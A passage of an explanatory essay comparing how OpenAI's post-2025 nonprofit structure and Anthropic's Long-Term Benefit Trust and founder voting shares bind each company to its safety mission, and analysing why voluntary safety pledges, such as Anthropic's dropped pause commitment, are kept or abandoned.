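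OpenAI's account is less adversarial. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it was fully complying with the law and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation and the PBC, praised the final structure and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

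| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the mission outrank profit? | Always | Never | In safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The company's management | Nothing beyond a minority stockholder's rights | Approval of safety and security decisions; appointment of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
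| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the foundation more shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI says this positions the foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will also bias the foundation towards speed, including when the SSC decides on a release. The committee's members wouldn't receive the money personally, but a foundation can still press for commercial results, as Novo Nordisk's did.

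Around the same time, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings, which had described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The OpenAI Foundation now gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, treats the change as removing safety from the mission. The legal effect is probably small, because a court would look at the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, where the restructuring left the mission unchanged. Jennings's office describes this mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The shorter wording may still make it easier for staff to think that shipping useful products is the mission.

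### What must OpenAI do?

OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings made very similar terms a condition of her decision not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

The most important clause suspends the usual balancing duty of PBC directors. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's PBC charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Suppose the dispute over the odd test results reaches OpenAI's board. A director may not vote against another month of testing because it would cost $1 billion in sales, but may do so because the model would speed up medical research or because a careless rival would get ahead. The clause therefore leaves room for the argument that OpenAI must win the race. It is also unclear whether directors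 may consider revenue that pays for the mission.

The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board, not the PBC's. Under the memorandum, the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve its safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so executives could not refuse it the extra month by pointing out that the model had passed every planned test. The committee's chair, currently the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, must stay off the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings. He also receives whatever safety information that board receives, but this would not include the odd results if executives never told the board about them.

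The foundation's "Class N" shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also let it remove them. As long as the foundation keeps these shares, the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. The PBC must also provide, free of charge, whatever staff, technology and other support the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

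Other clauses are meant to keep the boards independent and the public informed. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, though the PBC's board decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise her independence. Within a year, at least one foundation director besides Kolter had to serve only on the foundation's board. The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission.

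### Who can make OpenAI comply?

The memorandum is binding because either side can take a dispute under it to the San Francisco Superior Court. It gives California's attorney general an easier case than charity law alone would. Bonta would normally have to show that the foundation's directors had neglected their duties or misused its assets, but under the memorandum he would only need to show, for example, that a required report was missing. Jennings can also act, since Delaware law makes her the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

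Bonta has shown he is willing to go to court. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and deception, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The memorandum sets no penalties for breaking it. A court could probably order OpenAI to publish a missing report or appoint a missing director, but the mission-only rule would be much harder to enforce. Directors rarely write down that they put money first, and judges usually defer to directors who say in good faith that a launch served the mission. OpenAI might also dispute which of the memorandum's main terms are promises. They appear as "representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact, although the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce them.

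OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, but it can change its structure. The foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense during that time, but he has no veto and would have to ask a court to stop the change. The memorandum also lets the foundation give up its Class N shares. So nonprofit control lasts only as long as the foundation's directors want to keep it, unless an attorney general persuades a court that giving it up would breach their duties.

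Outsiders can see little of how any of this works. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year, but nothing about these meetings is public. OpenAI also hasn't published the SSC's contract with the PBC or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

### Could a founder enforce the original mission?

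Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued to enforce its original purpose. In *Musk v. Altman*, he argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to develop AI for the public rather than for private gain. He accused Altman and others of breaching that trust by building a business that enriched insiders and investors. OpenAI denied making any such commitment. It said Musk had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his own control and was now trying to harm a competitor of his company xAI.

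Donors can rarely bring such claims, but Musk's went to trial in federal court in 2026. On 18 May an advisory jury, which makes a recommendation to the judge, found that he had sued too late. The law limits how long people may wait to sue once they know, or should know, about the alleged wrong. OpenAI had announced its profit-making company in 2019, and Musk did not sue until 2024.

The jury found that Musk sued too late, so its finding does not settle whether his gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI breached it. The case shows how a gradual change can escape a private lawsuit. Each step may look too small to sue over, and by the time the direction is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the early steps. An attorney general could still raise the underlying question, since the memorandum with the California Attorney General preserves both sides' rights in other litigation. But Bonta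 would find it awkward to attack a restructuring he had agreed not to oppose.

### The first year under the agreements

The trial also produced the best public evidence of how the SSC works. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He also said it had met no resistance. This counts against the claim Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays did little harm to the business.

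Weissman's criticism is more persuasive when applied to the foundation's power to remove directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the PBC's board neglected the mission, most of the foundation's directors would be judging themselves. Sitting on both boards creates less of a legal conflict over the extra month, because a director must put the mission first on safety issues on either board. The psychological conflict remains, since she may spend the morning discussing a revenue target and the afternoon deciding whether to delay a launch.

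Some directors have further interests in OpenAI's growth. Before the latest appointment, six of the foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A director whose company sells products built on OpenAI's models has a secondary interest in getting new models sooner, though these ties don't show that any director has misjudged a risk.

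On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the second nonprofit-only seat. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing fits, but a company looking for a compliant director would be unlikely to choose someone known for warning about AI. The other nine directors can outvote him and Kolter, but the two can make sure the board hears the case for caution.

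The SSC may not have enough help to use its powers well. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The foundation also had no chief executive. This is puzzling, because the foundation's board can decide what support it reasonably needs and require the PBC to provide it. The foundation could also hire its own evaluators, who would be more independent than people borrowed from the PBC. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays that figure from The New York Times, and although much of the wealth is presumably in OpenAI shares, a few evaluators would cost very little by comparison.

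The directors may see no need for such staff. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit oversees the PBC. But if other directors see the nonprofit the same way, they are unlikely to give the SSC its own staff.

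It is also unclear which decisions the SSC can block. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", except to include whatever the committee itself acts on. A request for another month of tests surely qualifies, but next year's budget for the safety team or lobbying against a safety law may not. If directors classify such a decision as ordinary business, they may weigh profit again, so it matters a great deal who classifies it. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the SSC about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

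The annual report could answer many of these questions. If the year runs from the restructuring, the first report was due by late October 2026. None had appeared by September, according to Not For Private Gain, and there was still no public sign of one in early December. But the memorandum gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of 2026 or later. A fixed deadline would make it easy for Bonta to prove that the report was late.

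### What would a stock market listing change?

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control, because the Class N shares would still carry the sole power to appoint directors. Investors might press to change the share classes, but weakening the foundation's rights would require the foundation's consent and notice to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

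Stockholders can already remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation opposes a removal with 26% of the shares, investors who want the removal need the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. Selling new shares dilutes the foundation's stake, and if it fell to 20%, they would need only about 83%. Investors could therefore remove directors for being cautious, but the foundation would still choose the replacements.

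Going public would also help people who want more caution, because the lower threshold for listed companies would let many more stockholders sue over the directors' balancing duty. No court has decided whether such a suit could also enforce OpenAI's mission-only rule. Companies that go public usually have to file their important contracts with the US securities regulator, so OpenAI might have to publish the SSC's contract with the PBC. Investors could then read, before buying shares, when the SSC, which owes them no duty, can hold back a product.

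## What binds Anthropic to its mission?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI is still planning its stock market listing. Anthropic's prospectus describes who controls the company. Anthropic was never a charity, so it had no charitable assets that would let a state attorney general demand terms like OpenAI's. Its mission depends on a purpose in its charter, a trust that elects most of the directors, and seven founders who hold just over half of the votes on most other matters.

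### A purpose and a trust

Anthropic's current charter defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who read copies of the state filings. The newer wording is more focused on the long term, but neither version ranks safety above returns. An executive could defend another month of testing as responsible development, but could just as easily defend launching a useful model as a benefit to humanity.

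Anthropic's directors have only the ordinary PBC duty to balance this purpose against other interests. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they may therefore count $1 billion in lost sales against the extra month of testing.

PBC status permits directors to consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic said in 2023 that this was not enough for a technology that might do unprecedented harm to people who never deal with the company. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

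An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set it up, who can sue trustees who neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve Anthropic's purpose rather than particular people. Since there are no beneficiaries to enforce the trust, its designers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, according to Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement. If the trustees did nothing while executives ignored alarming test results before a launch, the people entitled to sue the trustees might profit from that launch.

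The trust holds a single Class T share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The share has no economic rights and generally no vote on ordinary stockholder matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and this power does not let them order another month of tests. They would have to persuade the board or replace enough directors to change its decision, and a rushed launch could be over before they finished.

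The trustees would also have to know about the odd results. They can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse if a request would expose customers' secrets or take clearly excessive effort. They also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company, but a launch that executives approve in the normal way may not require notice. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. But it also gave an example of the trust's work that comes close to the case of the disputed month. In that example, the trust makes sure that leaders have an incentive to test for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

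### Who fills the seven seats?

Anthropic's board had seven seats in September 2026, one of them vacant, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, are also directors. The trust had already appointed Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, when it appointed Narasimhan in April 2026. Anthropic announced then that the trust's appointees were now a majority, so Hastings and Liddell are presumably among them.

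The trust elects four of the seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three, but the founders have 50.1% of those votes and can choose the winners alone. In 2023, Anthropic created a seat for its more recent investors to fill, but outside investors now have no seat they can fill against the founders' wishes.

The seventh director also needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. If this seat is one of the trust's four, the trustees can freely fill only three seats and would need the founders' approval to complete a majority. If it is one of the other three, the rule changes little for now, because the founders can already decide who gets it.

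A founder also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, so they don't require this committee to be independent. Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan and Liddell, who are not founders, make up a separate safety and risk committee. As PBC directors, they must weigh returns as well as safety, whereas the members of OpenAI's SSC answer to a nonprofit.

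### How four founders can direct half the votes

The founders hold their votes through a company called Founder LLC, which owns one Class F share. The share has no economic rights, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes. All seven together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so four would own about 6%.

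Other shareholders have much less influence. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and carry votes only on limited matters. According to Business Standard, citing The Information, the employees' votes act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

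According to the same report, founder control lasts as long as at least three of the seven founders keep a minimum number of shares. After the Class F share disappears, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. Most large American companies have abandoned this system because it makes boards slower to respond to stockholders. It also makes a hostile takeover harder, which matters to a company that worries about its models being controlled by people who would misuse them.

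Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the founders' extra votes were meant partly to insulate them from outside shareholders. An investor who wants a model released this week can't threaten to vote Amodei off the board, but the founders can also ignore investors who want more caution. According to The Straits Times, Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's outside stockholders could sue over the balancing duty if they held $2 million of shares, but they could not win an ordinary vote without the founders' support.

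The founders therefore need to be good judges of safety, and they have a large financial stake in what they decide. At the offer price, each held shares worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive to launch early, but founders who care about the causes they support still have a reason to want a higher share price.

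### Who can overrule the trustees?

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed its terms to be changed. The trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders. They could also agree on changes with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. The limit was presumably there because the trustees would then have been negotiating with people they had chosen.

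A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew, but its announcement gave no percentages. The company reasoned that few people get such a design right at the first attempt, and that it would have less need for changes as it gained experience.

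The founders' new share changes who could use a power like this. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors hold at most 49.9% of the general votes, so if the Class F share counts in a vote on the trust, those investors can't reach a supermajority without the founders. In this respect the trust is safer from impatient investors than it was in 2023.

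It is less clear that the trust is safe from Anthropic's own founders and employees. Many employees joined because they cared about safety, but they also own shares worth far more than their salaries. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before their board reinstated Altman. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's staff could instead help the founders overrule the trustees with a vote.

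Abandoning PBC status would take more agreement. By default, the founders alone could supply the necessary majority of votes, but the board would have to propose the change, and the directors the trust elects could refuse. KSL adds that if the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

### What have the trustees done so far?

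Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and announced that majority about 17 months early. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's influence in 2026, agrees only with qualifications that the trust really elects a majority. Choosing directors is the only publicly visible use of the trust's formal power. The trustees are not known to have removed a director or opposed a launch.

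They may not have needed to. Directors who know that the trustees can replace them may act carefully without a public fight, and trustees who trust the directors have little reason to intervene. But a trust with no real influence would leave the same public record. Kolter's testimony that the SSC twice asked OpenAI to delay a model is better evidence of influence than anything yet public about the LTBT, even though he didn't say which models.

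Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. By July 2026 only Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, remained from that group. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee.

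According to Anthropic, Bernanke said when he joined the trust that AI's effects would depend partly on the institutions people build around it. Few people have more experience of institutions under pressure. But deciding whether odd test results are noise requires a different kind of knowledge, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members can ask the company for resources, which might include technical help, but advisers from Anthropic's staff would own shares in the company.

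### What investors bought

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term. It also says that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. An unwanted takeover or a stockholder vote to remove directors would be harder.

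These warnings make caution legally safer for Anthropic, because an investor who read them before buying would struggle to claim she was misled if the company later postponed a launch. But Anthropic says in them only that it may put the mission first, so nobody could use them to force it to delay.

Investors were keen to buy anyway. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the close Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may have to issue later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The public offering raised $81.3 billion. About $1.9 billion of that went to the founders,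 who sold more than 23 million of their own shares. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

Buyers may have trusted the founders, or expected the mission to cost very little. Some probably gave it little thought. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that index funds, which must buy whatever joins the index they track, could account for up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

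### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic released a 20-page Public Benefit Report in October 2026. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* describes the report, which has five "pillars", and takes its title from the name of the first. That pillar is a distant aim. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

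In the foreword, Daniela Amodei describes people's successes with Claude, such as health workers in Burkina Faso who used it to turn clinic registers into dashboards that flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The report also admits shortcomings, including that safeguards against misuse sometimes block legitimate researchers and that Anthropic can take days or weeks to verify the people it might exempt. These disclosures are useful, but this problem annoys paying customers, so admitting it is weak evidence of how Anthropic balances safety against money. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often its safety staff asked for more time and how often they got it.

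Delaware law doesn't require anyone outside Anthropic to check the report, so unless the company's charter or bylaws are stricter, the board is assessing itself. The trustees could ask for the evidence behind the report, but the public might never learn what they found. Daniela Amodei said in an interview that PBC status helps investors, employees and outsiders understand the company's intentions and "hold us accountable to them" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*). Investors are the only outsiders who can do that in court.

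Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good, subject to stockholders' approval. At the first day's closing value, those shares would be worth about $65 billion. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Like the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, these additions would provide more money for good causes if the company grew quickly. The fund could pay for a great deal of useful work, but it would not give anyone new power to delay a dangerous model.

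### Independent or powerless?

The designers wanted trustees who were independent but accountable. The trustees choose their own successors and own no stake, so neither executives nor investors can reward them with a rising share price. But they serve one-year terms and must consult the directors and chief executive about new trustees, and the company or its long-standing stockholders can sue them. Morley and colleagues argue that the stockholders' failsafe protects investors if the trustees act badly. This fear is reasonable, because five people with no money at risk could damage a very large company through poor judgement, and without an outside check nobody could correct them.

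Critics looked at the same checks and concluded that the trust might be unable to resist anyone. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the prospectus appeared, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, that Anthropic had not published the details, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus answers some of these objections, because it publicly describes the trust's powers and because outside stockholders have lost much of their influence to the founders. The objection about missing evidence still holds. Testing the trust's power would require the trustees to insist on something that both the founders and the employees opposed.

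Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, takes a middle position and considers the trust's authority watered down but not fundamentally changed. The share structure fits this view fairly well, since the trustees kept their power to elect a majority while the founders gained new ways to resist them. In a paper that Fortune (2026) described before Anthropic published its prospectus, Fried judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though he did not credit it with removing the tension between profit and mission. One difference he noted was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

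Fried was comparing corporate structures, and investors' ability to escape a bad one counts in its favour. For someone worried about safety, the same feature is a weakness. The six questions about binding commitments give these answers for the two companies:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The directors, and the trustees who elect most of them | The directors of the foundation and of the PBC |
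| What must directors do on safety? | Balance the mission, affected people and returns | Consider only the mission |
| Who can sue? | Stockholders; only the company and long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust | The attorneys general of California and Delaware; stockholders over the balancing duty |
| What can a court order? | A halt to a decision, though most claims against directors would fail | Compliance with the agreements, though breaches of the mission-only rule are hard to prove |
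| Who can change the arrangement? | The trustees with the stockholders; on Mowshowitz's reading, also the founders with the employees | The foundation, after giving the attorneys general notice of major changes |
| Who can see whether the company complies? | The trustees, on request; the public, through securities filings and the company's own report | The SSC, and the attorneys general in private meetings |

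OpenAI's rules are stricter, and public officials can enforce them. OpenAI also has a committee that can impose the extra month of testing directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only change who makes that decision. Anthropic's advantage is that its overseers are more independent. Its trustees have no shares, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise, and several have business ties to it.

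Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Anthropic's founders and employees would not need permission from any public official to weaken the trust.

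## What is an unenforceable pledge worth?

Many of AI developers' best-known safety promises appear only in blog posts and policy documents, which no court is likely to enforce. A company may keep such a pledge anyway, because people who relied on it can punish the company for breaking it. Customers can move to a rival, engineers can leave, and journalists can report the breach. Governments that had left the industry alone may decide to regulate it.

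### When is a promise worth keeping?

Suppose the executive's company has publicly promised not to release a model until it has explained every odd test result. If she refuses the safety team another month, the company now also loses its reputation for keeping its word. Game theorists analyse such promises as repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other year after year. In the simplest version, the company keeps the pledge as long as

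gain from breaking it < δ/(1 − δ) × v

Here v is the yearly value of being trusted, through extra sales, easier hiring and lighter regulation, and δ is the weight the company gives to next year relative to this year. If δ is 0.8, a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth 64 cents. A company that breaks its word gains once but loses v in every later year. In today's money, those losses add up to δ/(1 − δ) × v.

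If v is $0.5 billion and δ is 0.8, the losses are $0.4 billion for next year, $0.32 billion for the year after, and so on, for a total of $2 billion. The company would keep its promise if the month's delay cost $1 billion, as in the earlier example, but would break it to avoid a five-month pause that cost $5 billion. These figures are invented, and the limit is sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

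| Change to the example | Largest gain the pledge can withstand |
|---|---|
| None | $2bn |
| Outsiders notice only half of all breaches | $1bn |
| People forgive a breach after two years | $0.7bn |
| The company sees a 30% chance each year of gaining a decisive lead | $0.6bn |

The last row is the most worrying for AI. A company with a decisive lead needs trust less, because its customers have nowhere better to go and governments may depend on it. If a company's leaders see a 30% chance each year of gaining such a lead, they should multiply δ by 0.7, which lowers it from 0.8 to 0.56. Even a one in six chance would lower the limit to $1 billion. Reputation therefore restrains a company least when its leaders think they are about to gain a decisive lead, which may also be when a careless release would do the most harm.

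### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. According to Quartz's summary of Fortune's report, a vice-president of research repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. By the time Fortune's report appeared, the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team into its other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

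OpenAI gave no public reason for the shortfall at the time, and did not immediately answer Quartz's questions. Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with the team. OpenAI could also have said that it still had three years to deliver. A promise this vague is easy to break because outsiders can't tell when the company has broken it. The shortfall became public only because insiders talked. OpenAI had promised a share of the computers it owned in 2023, so the pledge should have become easier to keep as it bought more.

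OpenAI made a more precise promise in its Preparedness Framework, which covers safety. The framework set out no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, but OpenAI said it would add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had classed Astra as critical for hacking without updating the framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the document, and it slowed some training in the meantime, so it took the danger seriously, but it had promised to add the safeguards first. Critics could point this out by reading the framework.

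### Promises that grew expensive

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never publicly invoked this clause. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general require the PBC to adopt the charter as its principles, which may give the clause some legal weight, but Not For Private Gain still asked OpenAI to confirm that it stands by the promise.

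OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and has the right values. Anthropic might have claimed to qualify when it was ahead in September 2026, and OpenAI could have disputed all three points in good faith. Even if a rival clearly qualified, OpenAI would stand to gain a huge amount by breaking the promise, because the clause requires it to stop competing when the reward for winning is closest.

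Google's pledge on weapons was easier to test. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed these exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

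Staff pressure evidently mattered in 2018, since Google gave up a customer. By 2025 the military market for AI was larger and rivals were competing for it, so the pledge cost more to keep. Hassabis and Manyika may have sincerely believed that the world had changed. The pledge still lasted more than six years, longer than most of the other promises discussed here have existed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

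In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and assigned safeguards to each level. It said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide the required safeguards. A footnote added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose the same risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

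Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two sets of safeguards. The company plans to maintain the first set whatever its rivals do. It recommends the second, stricter set to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" it alone. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

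Some promises to delay remain. For example, if Anthropic is clearly the only company with a model that could double the pace of AI progress, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Reputation may do little to enforce this, since a company with such a lead has less need of trust. But it also has less to lose by waiting when no rival is close enough to catch up in the meantime. The promise lapses once Anthropic itself no longer believes it has a significant lead.

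The old pledge was never as firm as it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces the history of the pledge's escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from 2024, extended it to any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

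The pledge did have some effect while it lasted. In a post explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) said that it had built better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because it had to comply with its own policy. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk was low. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like the policy, because many busy teams had to cooperate. Both accounts come from inside the company. But Anthropic has promised to keep these filters even though they hurt its business. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says they block enough legitimate biology that competitors advertise their own looser filters. Anthropic has so far kept the promise that hurts its business somewhat and dropped the one that might have stopped it, as the repeated game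 would predict.

### Can a strict pledge distort the judgement it depends on?

Karnofsky argues that the pledge was making Anthropic's risk assessments less trustworthy. The next thresholds required protection against hackers backed by foreign states, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but people seldom notice motivated reasoning in themselves.

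A pledge to pause penalizes a company for an alarming test result, so the people who interpret results have a stronger interest in finding them reassuring, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high.

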